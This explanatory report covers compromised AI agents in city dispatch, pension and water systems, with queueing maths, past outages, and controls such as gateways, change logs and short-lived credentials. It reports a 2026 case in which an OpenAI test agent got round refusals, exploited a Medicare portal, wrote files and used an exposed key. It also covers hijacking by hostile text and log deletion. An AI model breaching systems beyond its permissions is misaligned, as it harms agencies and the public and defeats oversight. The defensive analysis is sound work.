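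A crew usually discovers that an address is wrong when it arrives. Suppose a crew could reach a patient in eight minutes, but the agent has changed the street in the dispatch record. The crew drives eight minutes to the wrong house, spends three minutes looking for the patient and needs ten more to reach the right one, so help arrives after 21 minutes. A caller who is still conscious and on the line can shorten the search.

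Dispatch staff may never notice a wrong priority. If the agent marks a stroke as a minor injury, the call looks like every other minor injury on the list, where long waits are normal. The caller may ring back, or a clinician may notice that the symptoms in the notes don't match the code. If neither happens, the record will later show that the ambulance arrived within the target time for a minor injury.

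If the agent marks a crew as available while it is still at the hospital, the dispatcher discovers the error when trying to send it and loses the time it takes to choose another. Marking an idle crew as busy is harder to detect, because nobody tries to send it and the crew may think it is having a quiet shift. Permission to mark crews as available is therefore less dangerous than permission to set any status, although the two may look similar in a list of access rights.

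Leaked caller data can harm people later and outside the service, for instance if a violent man learns the address from which his former partner called for help. The leak doesn't delay the response, and the control room would see nothing unusual. In January 2024, a ransomware attack disabled the CAD system in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county and its consultants looked for signs that the attackers had copied data from it and found none, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

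### A queueing example

Hiding a few idle crews can make callers wait much longer. Suppose a city has ten ambulances, each job takes an hour on average, and seven calls arrive per hour. Sometimes all ten ambulances are out when a call arrives, and the caller has to wait for one to come free.

The standard calculation uses a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. Let *c* be the number of ambulances and *a* the average number that the calls would keep busy, which here is 7 calls × 1 hour = 7.

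P(wait) = Q ÷ (S + Q)

Q = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for every k from 0 to c − 1

Mean wait = P(wait) × average job length ÷ (c − a)

The mean includes the callers who don't wait at all. The drive to the patient comes on top.

| Ambulances the dispatcher can see | Chance that a caller has to wait | Mean wait, all callers | Mean wait, those who have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
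| 10 | 22% | 4.4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 38% | 11.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 64% | 38.1 minutes | 60 minutes |

If the agent wrongly shows two of the city's ten ambulances as unavailable, the mean wait rises from about 4.4 minutes to about 38. Ten ambulances can finish three more jobs an hour than the calls require, but eight can finish only one more, so losing a fifth of the fleet removes two-thirds of the spare capacity. With seven, the queue would keep growing for as long as the fault lasted.

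These figures rest on several assumptions. Calls arrive at random, at the same average rate all day. Job times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. Crews take calls in the order they came in, and no neighbouring service helps. Real job times probably vary less, which would shorten the waits. If every job took exactly an hour, the waits would be roughly half as long. The 38-minute wait is a long-run average, and the queue needs many hours to build up to that level.

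#### Priority rules and radio contact

Ambulance services prioritize the most urgent calls. Suppose two of the seven calls each hour are life-threatening and go to the front of the queue, but crews finish any job they have started. With ten visible ambulances, the urgent callers wait an average of 1.7 minutes and the others 5.5. With eight, the averages rise to 6.4 minutes and about 51. The average over all callers is still 38 minutes, but most of the delay now falls on the less urgent callers, who can better tolerate it.

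That protection works only if the priorities are right. If the agent has hidden two ambulances, marking a cardiac arrest as routine raises the patient's expected wait from 6.4 minutes to 51. With all ten ambulances visible, the same false priority raises it only from 1.7 minutes to 5.5. An attacker who can edit both fields can therefore do far more harm than the two edits would cause separately.

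Dispatchers can end the fault by radioing the crews, but the calculation assumes that none of them does. A dispatcher who sees calls piling up might ask every crew where it is and find two of them parked at their stations. If that happens within half an hour, the queue will have had little time to grow.

### London, October 1992

On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service began relying fully on software that chose ambulances with as little human help as possible. The case shows what happens when a dispatch system holds wrong information about its crews, though it involved no AI agent or attacker.

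The software needed near-perfect data on where each vehicle was and whether it was free. Crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none, radio black spots blocked messages, and some crews drove a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. As the morning got busier, the software had the correct position and status of fewer and fewer ambulances. It sent two vehicles to one incident, or sent a distant vehicle when a closer one was free. It put calls that crews had already attended back on the waiting list. Warnings scrolled off the top of the screen before staff could read them.

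The South West Thames Regional Health Authority traced how each problem made the others worse. Callers who had waited too long rang again and blocked the lines, which pushed the average time to answer to a peak of around ten minutes. The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average October day. Much of the apparent surge in demand came from duplicate calls and people asking where their ambulance was. The Independent reported that some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

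Suppose two of the ten ambulances in the queueing example are hidden and the other eight have to drive further, so that the average job takes 66 minutes instead of 60. The mean wait then rises from 38 minutes to more than three hours. With all ten ambulances in use, the same extra six minutes per job would raise the mean wait only from 4.4 to about 10 minutes.

Most of the faults in London's dispatch system existed before it collapsed. For months, staff had used the same software alongside printed copies of each call, and allocators had sat with radio operators and overruled bad choices. For the full launch, managers removed the paper, separated the allocators from the radio operators and told staff to keep voice contact to a minimum. The software hadn't changed in any relevant way in the preceding weeks, which is good evidence that people talking to crews had been correcting the data all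 along. A city that handed its dispatch records to an AI agent and then cut the control room's staff would lose the same safeguard.

The service returned to its partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computers locked up because a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle. The standby server didn't take over, and there was no record that anyone had tested it. Staff checked the voice tapes for lost calls and went back to paper. Few calls were coming in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

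Press coverage suggested that the October failure might have caused 20 deaths. The inquiry responded that coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991 and had not blamed it for a death in any of them. Those cases span almost a year before the failure, so the total doesn't show how many concerned the two days in October. The coroners' findings also don't show that the delays were harmless, because coroners judge each death individually.

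### Australia's failed emergency calls

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus began upgrading a network firewall. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia chose the wrong method, which shut down equipment without redirecting the calls that passed through it. Ordinary calls were rerouted, but calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed.

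The failure lasted about 14 hours and may have affected 605 emergency calls, 455 of which apparently never connected. According to AAP, an independent review by the executive Kerry Schott found that Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. Five people told an Optus call centre that they couldn't get through to Triple Zero, but the call centre didn't escalate their warnings. Staff at a network operations centre saw early alerts and attributed them to the upgrade. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement about the June alert in its cyber tests, when they traced suspicious activity to a known program and let it continue.

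Optus at first greatly underestimated the damage. At 2:52 p.m. it told the government that the failure had affected up to ten calls, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. A mobile phone that can't make an emergency call on its own network should switch to another company's. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, highlighted the review's finding that many phones had failed to switch.

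The number of deaths is still unsettled. Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, linked the failure to three, but The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reported in September 2026 that Optus had ultimately linked it to two and that coroners were still investigating. The regulator took Optus to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of the emergency-call rules, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus*. The Senate committee also wanted a review of the "fragmented" way authorities check on people whose calls have failed, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. Later in 2026, another Optus outage blocked 46 emergency calls, as Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*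 reports.

In the Australian case, most of the service kept working, which hid the part that had stopped. The city's agent couldn't cause that failure because it doesn't control a phone network. But if it altered one dispatch record in fifty, the correct records would hide the altered ones from the control room in the same way.

### Delay and survival

A delay of a few minutes can kill someone in cardiac arrest, whose heart has stopped pumping blood to the brain, though many other patients can wait that long without lasting harm. A rule of thumb in resuscitation training is that the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10% for each minute without chest compressions or a shock from a defibrillator, and by about 3 to 4% a minute if a bystander gives compressions. The rule describes people who collapse in front of a witness with a heart rhythm that a shock can correct, so it doesn't apply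 to every cardiac arrest or to other emergencies.

The call-taker is important because of the difference between the two rates. If the agent has hidden the nearest ambulance, the call-taker can still tell a relative how to do compressions while a crew drives from farther away. The Australians whose calls never connected didn't have the instructions or the ambulance.

A death in London during a later CAD failure shows how hard it is to attribute harm to a delay. In the early hours of 1 January 2017, someone called 999, the British emergency number, for a patient who was conscious and breathing. The call was put in the second-highest category, but there were too many serious calls to send an ambulance to each one immediately. The call-taker stayed on the line, heard that the patient had suddenly got worse and raised the priority. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes later, but the patient had died.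 London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) says the volume of calls and the manual dispatch system had potentially delayed treatment, but leaves it to the coroner to determine the effect of any delay.

A delay can lower many patients' chances of survival even if nobody can prove that a particular patient would have lived had help come sooner. So a lack of confirmed deaths after a dispatch failure is weak evidence that nobody died because of it.

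### Paper, radio, call-back and help from other centres

Dispatchers can keep a service going on paper for days. Bucks County's computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system was down for nine days after an attack on 21 January 2024, which county officials attributed to the ransomware group Akira, according to WHYY's *Bucks County’s 911 dispatch system up and running after 9-day outage*. Dispatchers wrote down the details of each call and relayed them to crews, and officials said no calls had been missed, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County’s 911 computer system partially restored after ransomware attack* (2024) reports. The officials' statement doesn't show how much longer crews took to arrive.

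London's experience in 2017 better shows how much paper slows dispatch, because the ambulance service used it on a very busy night and again on a quiet one. On New Year's Day the computer system failed at half past midnight. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and six, but regularly takes more than 2,500 on that night. Staff had trained on the paper system, which uses the same medical questions on index cards, but they couldn't keep up. On 26 April the service switched to paper overnight for planned maintenance and stayed on it until 13:30 because an upgrade went wrong. It found no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. Paper therefore works only when demand is low, so an attacker who could choose the moment would choose a night like New Year's Eve.

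Switching back also takes time. The computers were available again within 90 minutes on New Year's Day, but staff then had to copy the paper records into CAD while new calls came in, and normal service took another four hours to resume. When copying each record, staff can enter a wrong address or match a call to the wrong patient. After a hijacking, they would also have to work out which existing records they could trust, which a software crash doesn't normally require.

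All this helps only if somebody decides to switch. A false crew status doesn't prompt that decision the way a dead screen does, so the control room needs routine checks that don't depend on the CAD data. The simplest is a roll-call by radio. If each crew takes half a minute to report its position and status, ten crews take five minutes. Doing this every hour would stop any false status from lasting much more than an hour. A large service couldn't do an hourly roll-call on one channel. London had 305 emergency ambulances in 1993, and calling them all in turn would have taken about two and a half hours.

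Calling back can catch a wrong address before the crew reaches it. It works poorly for the most serious calls, when the caller may be unconscious or busy giving chest compressions, and it occupies a call-taker who could be answering someone else. The call-taker also has to ask for the address instead of reading out the one on the screen, because a frightened caller may agree to anything that sounds close. If the agent can edit phone numbers as well as addresses, the call-taker has to use the number in the telephone system's own log.

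Other centres can take over some of the calls. London asked neighbouring ambulance services for help on New Year's Day, but they were busy too and could do little. The service then let its phone system redirect calls automatically to other emergency services, which answered and assessed 494 of them. This relieved London's call-takers, but London still had to send the ambulances, and choosing crews on paper was the slower task. Transfer can also fail altogether if the other centre depends on the same software, a risk shown by the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

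A second centre also can't correct a false record it receives from the first. If the city's agent has already changed the address or hidden the nearest crew, the second centre's staff get the same false information, and they know the area less well and have no radio contact with the city's crews.

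## Pension and benefit records: theft, alteration and lost payments

A pension fund usually has until the next payment date to catch a false entry, far longer than an ambulance control room has. The harm is financial and social, as people lose money, fall into debt or have to prove who they are. A wrong record affects health only indirectly, for instance when a pensioner who hasn't been paid can't afford a carer or the rent.

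### From a record to a payment

The imaginary city's pension fund needs four kinds of record to pay someone. The identity record shows who the member is and whether they are alive. The contribution record shows how long they worked and what they paid in. The entitlement record shows how much the fund owes them, which the software calculates from the contribution record. The bank details determine where the money goes.

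Suppose the fund pays one-sixtieth of a member's final salary for each year of service. A member with 30 years of service and a final salary of 24,000 receives

30 × 24,000 ÷ 60 = 12,000 a year, or 1,000 a month

Once a month, the software picks out the living, eligible members and sends the bank a file of names, amounts and account numbers. The bank pays what the file lists, and in a large fund nobody reads it line by line. The city's agent can't send money itself, but its edits change what goes into the next file.

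| What a compromised agent does | Effect on the payment | Who probably notices | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies records | None | Security staff, or a victim of later fraud | Perhaps never |
| Changes a bank account | The full amount goes to someone else | The member | Within days of the payment date |
| Slightly lowers an entitlement | The member gets a little too little | An auditor, or a member who redoes the sum | Perhaps after years |
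| Enters a false death or ends eligibility | The payment stops | The member | Within days of the payment date |

### Copied records

In March 2023 attackers stole data from Capita, a British company that administers pensions for hundreds of organisations. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which fined Capita £14 million in October 2025, found that an employee had unintentionally downloaded a malicious file on 22 March. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour. The attackers copied nearly a terabyte of data a week after the download and launched ransomware on 31 March.

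The theft affected 6.6 million people and 325 pension scheme providers. On 11 May, six weeks after the attackers copied the files, Capita told one scheme, the Universities Superannuation Scheme, that the files included details of about 470,000 of its members, such as dates of birth and National Insurance numbers.

A fund can correct a bank account number that an intruder has changed, but it can't undo the copying of a pensioner's date of birth. Months after the fund has shut out the intruder, someone with the stolen details may still be able to phone, pass the identity questions and ask a clerk to redirect the pension to another account. After a theft, the fund should stop accepting the stolen details as proof of identity.

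### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent got into a system run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for welfare and child support payments and for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

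Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals and averages. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

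The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, showing that it could write as well as read. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, took credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated most of this on 18 September, while the agency's staff were still checking their logs.

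#### Three months to a public announcement

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
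| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs. It then waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia, and said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours later.

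In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to warn people even with partial information. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

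More of the activity became known after the first announcement. In September the deputy prime minister described the agents' contact with three other Australian sites as apparently normal use of public information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to government websites. TechRadar reports that the agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics. OpenAI later added that a model looking for wildfire figures had sent crafted queries to a New South Wales parks service and worked out database details that were not meant to be public.

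Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public still has no official explanation of the failure.

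Services Australia was also slow to deal with breaches unrelated to OpenAI. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises a national audit that found the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, largely because of malicious actors. So far, benefits agencies have dealt with far more attempts to get at their records by people than by AI agents.

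#### How the city's agent differs

OpenAI's agent had no account on the portal, so it had to find a flaw to get in, and it lost access when staff took the portal offline. The city's agent has a standing credential, so repairing flaws in the pension software wouldn't end its access.

The Medicare portal contained statistics and was separate from the agency's other systems, so the agent could not have used it to change a patient's record or a payment. The city's agent, however, edits the records that determine next month's payments.

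Services Australia depended on another company to search its agents' activity and report what it found. The city has an advantage in detecting misuse because it runs its own agent and can compare the agent's record of its work with the changes in the database. An edit that matches no member's request would stand out if someone looked for it.

When websites told the Medicare agent "no", as Albanese put it, the agent overreached by finding a way around them. If the city's pension fund told its agent to clear a backlog of enquiries and a rule blocked some of the edits, that agent might likewise treat the rule as an obstacle to the task. The fund therefore can't rely on its agent to respect a check that the agent can bypass.

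### Redirected payments

Suppose a pension fund pays 100,000 people 1,000 a month each, and a hijacked agent changes the bank details on record for 0.5% of them. In the first month, 500 people's payments, totaling 500,000, would go to the wrong accounts.

Now suppose the fund confirms every change of bank account with the member, using a phone number or address it already held before the request. If this stops 90% of the false changes, 50 get through, and the first month's loss falls to 50,000. In general,

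loss = members × share altered × share not stopped × monthly payment × months until corrected

The 90% figure is an assumption, and it would fall sharply if the agent could also edit phone numbers. A hijacker could then replace the phone number before changing the account, and the fund would call the hijacker to confirm the change. "Previously held" details therefore have to be ones that have stayed the same for some time, or that the fund stores where the agent's account can't alter them.

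Confirmation also delays some honest members' requests. Suppose 1,000 pensioners change banks each month and the fund can't reach 10% of them in time. It then holds up 100 genuine requests every month, including months without any attack. If it keeps paying the old account while it waits, most of these people lose nothing, but a payment to an account the member has closed will bounce.

The control reduces the number of victims, but each of the remaining 50 is still missing a whole month's pension. They will probably ring the fund within days, which should prevent a second month's loss. The fund may be able to recover some of the money if the recipient hasn't withdrawn it, but a pensioner with rent due can't wait for the banks to return it.

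### False death records

A false death entry stops the payment and can spread well beyond the pension fund. The US Social Security Administration collects death reports from states, funeral homes, families and others, and shares its records with other agencies. Banks and credit bureaus also use death data that originates there. The administration said in 2025 that it receives more than three million reports a year and that fewer than one-third of 1% are wrong. That could still mean as many as 10,000 living people are recorded as dead each year.

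In 2025, The Seattle Times described the case of Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old Seattle man who had been wrongly recorded as dead. He found out in February, when his bank sent his wife a letter offering condolences and telling her that it had taken $5,201 in benefits out of their account. His monthly payments had also stopped. It took him several weeks of phone calls and a long visit to a Social Security office to get the record corrected and the money back.

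Johnson's case shows why these errors come to light quickly. Someone who has lost a whole payment has a strong reason to complain, and the record is plainly false. But correcting the original entry doesn't correct every copy. A bank that received the false death report last month may keep the account frozen until it receives the correction, and lenders may go on rejecting the person's applications because a credit bureau still lists them as dead.

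Wrongly recording someone as dead can also expose their personal information. The Social Security Administration published a file of people who had died, which revealed the Social Security numbers of living people it had listed by mistake. Its inspector general counted more than 36,000 such people between May 2007 and April 2010. Correcting the records could not undo the publication.

People with authority over the records can also enter false deaths on purpose. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that the administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its death records to pressure them to leave the country. The system accepted the entries because they came from authorised users, and it would probably have accepted them from a hijacked agent too.

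In the imaginary fund, a sudden batch of false deaths would be fairly easy to spot. If 3% of its pensioners die each year, the fund should record about 250 deaths a month, and 500 false ones in a single month would triple that figure. A handful of false deaths aimed at particular people would not be noticeable in the total, so the fund also needs to check individual entries, for example against the official register of deaths.

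### Robodebt

An entitlement can be wrong even if every record behind it is correct. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used income averaging to look for welfare overpayments. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, involved no AI agent or intruder. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

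Suppose a benefit falls by half of any income above 100 a fortnight. Someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows 26,000 for the year, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. The software treats that average as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit. Half of the 900 above the threshold is 450, so it calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = 5,850, though the person owes nothing.

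People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The royal commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing such debts. The distress of a false debt can therefore be dangerous before anyone loses their home.

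The people affected noticed the errors early, and many complained publicly in the summer of 2016–17. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the method until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. It began large-scale refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation in September 2025.

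An audit trail wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, because the software did what the government told it to do. A city could make the same kind of mistake by telling its agent to recover overpayments and letting it infer them from incomplete data. Some people won their Robodebt appeals, but the government didn't apply the results to everyone else with the same kind of debt. According to IDM, the national audit found that Services Australia still hadn't fully implemented the royal commission's recommendations on data matching.

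### Errors that last for years

A member whose pension is slightly too low receives nothing that draws attention to the error, unlike Robodebt's victims, who received letters demanding money. If the city's agent changes a service record from 30 years to 29, the monthly pension falls from 1,000 to 966.67. Few people would know from memory which amount is correct, and someone who has just retired has no earlier payment to compare with the new one.

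If the agent does this to 500 members, together they lose about 16,700 a month. After two and a half years, they have lost 500,000, as much as the redirected payments cost in one month. Nobody gains from the change unless an attacker has another motive, such as discrediting the fund. An agent could also cause it by accident if it misreads old employment records.

Small errors can last much longer than that. In 2021 the UK's National Audit Office reported that the government had underpaid an estimated 134,000 people by more than £1 billion in state pension, an average of about £8,900 each. The errors, some dating back to 1985, were caused by complicated rules, old computer systems and the amount of manual work. The government recognised the scale of the problem only in 2020, after pensioners and a former pensions minister had raised individual cases. It then needed several years to check the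 records, and some pensioners died before it reached theirs.

A long delay also leaves the fund without a correct recent backup. Suppose the fund copies its database every night and keeps each copy for 90 days. If the agent lowers the entitlements on 1 January, every remaining copy will contain the false figures by early April. An older copy, if the fund has kept one, would have the right service records but lack months of genuine changes, including new retirements, deaths and bank accounts.

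### Holding, checking and restoring payments

The fund can stop false edits in the days before each payment. A payment hold delays new bank details until a set time has passed or somebody has confirmed them. If the fund accepts changes until the night before it pays, staff may have no time to check a false edit, so the hold has to last at least as long as staff need to reach the member. Some banks can also check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient. That check doesn't depend on the fund's database, though it can reject a genuine member whose name is spelled differently at the bank.

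The fund can require a second person to approve sensitive changes, such as a new bank account or a recorded death. The second person adds little if they see only the form the agent filled in. They need something the agent didn't produce, such as the member's original letter or a note of a phone call with the member. Even the original letter isn't enough if an outsider forged it. Checking 1,000 genuine bank changes a month, at five minutes each, would take a clerk about 83 hours, or roughly half of one full-time job.

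Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records that ought to agree. The simplest version compares this month's total payments with last month's, but redirected payments don't change the total of 100 million, because the fund pays the same amounts to different accounts. A count of changed accounts would reveal the redirection by rising from about 1,000 to 1,500. The reduced entitlements would lower the total by less than 0.02%, too little to distinguish from the effect of ordinary deaths and retirements. To find them, the fund has to compare its service records with the employers' records, which the agent can't edit.

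The most useful record for recovery is a log that shows the old value, the new value, the account that made the change and the request that prompted it. The fund should store this log where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. If staff find 500 false bank accounts, they can restore the 500 old values without rolling back the whole database. They still have to separate the false edits from the agent's genuine ones, since the log lists both under the agent's account. The log helps only if it goes back to before the error, so a pension fund may need to keep it for decades.

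People who have lost a payment need money before this work is finished. The fund could make an emergency payment of, say, a quarter of the usual pension to anyone who reports a missing payment and proves their identity in person. For all 500 victims in the example, that would cost 125,000. Staff need a way to issue it without the main database, which may still list the person as dead or show the attacker's account. People who can't leave home would need a visit or a trusted representative. The fund would also have to accept a small loss to false claims.

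An appeal is for disputes between the fund and a member over what the member is owed. The person hearing it needs access to the original evidence and the power to change the record. Where possible, the fund should keep paying the undisputed amount and delay collecting any alleged debt until the appeal is over. If an appeal succeeds because of a faulty rule or a batch of bad edits, staff should search for every other record with the same fault, since most of the people affected won't have appealed.

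## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

The pension fund's holds and record comparisons catch a false edit after the agent has made it. A city can also put checks between the agent and the systems it writes to, so that some requests fail even though the login is valid.

### One request, from login to log

Suppose rain muddies the river, and the imaginary city's agent tries to raise the plant's chlorine dose target from 1.5 to 1.7 mg/L. In the original scenario, it would write the new number straight into SCADA. Here, the city has removed the account it used for this, so the agent can only send proposals to a gateway, a small conventional program with no language model. Only the gateway and the operators can change the target.

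The gateway first checks the agent's identity. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent that isn't on it. The gateway then looks up the agent's permissions, which in this case allow it only to propose one value at one plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes permissions this narrow, with separate rights to read and write individual data points inside a controller.

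Next, the gateway compares the number with a permitted range and with the target over the past hour. If the proposal passes, an operator approves or refuses it. If the operator approves, the gateway writes that number to SCADA. It must not ask the agent for the number again, because a hijacked agent could show the operator 1.7 and then supply a different number. Finally, the gateway reads the target back from SCADA and logs the old value, the new value, the agent and the operator.

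The gateway has to check permission again for every request. NCSC-NZ describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, and the agent keeps relying on the old permission decision. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

This log, like the pension fund's change log, has to be out of the agent's reach. In another of NCSC-NZ's hypothetical examples, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent does both because it has broad write access. NCSC-NZ advises running agents where they can't write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*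 (2025) adds that the AI should appear in the log under an identity distinct from any person or ordinary machine. If the agent used an operator's account, an investigator could not tell the agent's changes from the operator's.

### What each limit stops

No single limit on a credential deals with all four routes to misuse described earlier: hostile text, stolen keys, corrupted add-ons and overreach.

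| Limit | Where it helps most | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each service | Hostile text that arrives through one service | Misuse within that service |
| Token that expires after the task | A stolen key | Hijacking of the agent during the task |
| Read-only access | False commands and edits by any route | Copying of data, bad advice to staff |
| Revocation | Any route, once staff have noticed it | Everything done before then |
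| Least privilege | Overreach, and add-ons that inherit the agent's rights | Harmful use of the rights the task needs |

The imaginary city's biggest weakness is that one agent has three accounts. If the city instead ran three agents with separate identities, a hostile letter to the pension fund would reach an agent with no login for the water plant. But this separation weakens if the agents pass text to one another.

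Short expiry times work best against a one-time leak, such as a key left in an old configuration file. Someone who copies a one-year key at a random moment can use it for six months on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. But an intruder who stays on the agent's computer can copy each new token.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Some services verify a token's signature but don't check with the issuer that the token is still valid, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Issuing tokens with short lifetimes limits how long this can continue.

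Even under least privilege, an agent keeps the permissions its job requires. An agent that updates pensioners' bank details needs permission to change them, but the fund can still deny it permission to edit the phone numbers that staff use to confirm those changes.

Limiting an agent's credentials is particularly hard at water plants. According to CISA's zero trust guide, most operational technology (OT) networks run without authentication or encryption, and operators sometimes share accounts. A twenty-year-old controller may be unable to tell the agent from an engineer. The guide therefore recommends controls above the device level, especially a jump host, a hardened computer through which all remote access must pass. The city's gateway could run alongside the jump host. But if a contractor's modem also connects to the controller, commands sent through the modem bypass the gateway's checks.

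The guide also advises against connecting the office and plant login systems directly. If they were connected, an intruder who took over the office directory could create or alter the plant account of an agent that works mainly in the office. The guide also calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and says operators need a short-lived, closely audited account that works when the normal checks fail. If the agent could reach that account, it could get around every limit in the table.

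### Chlorine limits in practice

The invented city lets its agent propose targets from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L and move the target by at most 0.2 mg/L in any hour. The target is now 1.5 mg/L and hasn't changed for several hours.

| Proposed target (mg/L) | Within 1.0 to 2.0? | Change of 0.2 or less? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Goes to the operator |
| 1.9 | Yes | No | Rejected |
| 0.9 | No | No | Rejected |
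| 11 | No | No | Rejected |

The request for 11, when the limit is 2.0, might come from an attacker or from a lost decimal point. Either way, the gateway should reject it and raise an alarm. Some programs reduce an excessive value to the highest one permitted, but here that would turn an obviously wrong request into one that looks ordinary.

A patient hijacker can still reach 2.0 mg/L if the operator approves each step. The agent can move the target to 1.7 at nine o'clock, 1.9 at ten and 2.0 at eleven, which raises the dose by a third in two hours. This is harmless in the invented plant, because 2.0 mg/L is half the US annual limit. The ceiling therefore prevents harm even if nobody notices the hijacking.

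To enforce the hourly limit, the gateway has to add up all changes over the past hour, including operators' own changes. A programmer could easily make it compare each proposal only with the current target, which would let an agent go from 1.0 to 2.0 in five steps within a minute.

The lower limit on the chlorine dose protects people less well than the upper limit. In the earlier storm example, dirty water used up 3 mg/L of chlorine, and the plant needed a dose of 3.5 mg/L. Even the highest dose the agent may request would then leave no chlorine in the water. A narrow range prevents some accidents, but here the gateway would keep refusing an honest agent's requests for more chlorine, so repeated refusals need to alert an operator who can set a higher dose.

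False readings can defeat both the limits and the approver. Suppose the water uses up 1.2 mg/L of the 1.5 mg/L dose, leaving a residual of 0.3 mg/L, but the analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high because it has drifted or someone has tampered with it.

| Time | Approved target (mg/L) | True residual (mg/L) | Residual on the screen (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9:00 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| After 9:00 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
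| After 10:00 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two permitted steps remove all the protection, if we ignore the time the water takes to reach the analyser. The screen still shows 0.5 mg/L, the chlorine residual that Ontario's guidelines required in Walkerton. The agent and the operator have both acted sensibly on the same wrong reading. An operator who tested a sample by hand would find the error. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, but an operator needs time and a reason to doubt the screen to do this.

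### Keeping hostile text out of the plan

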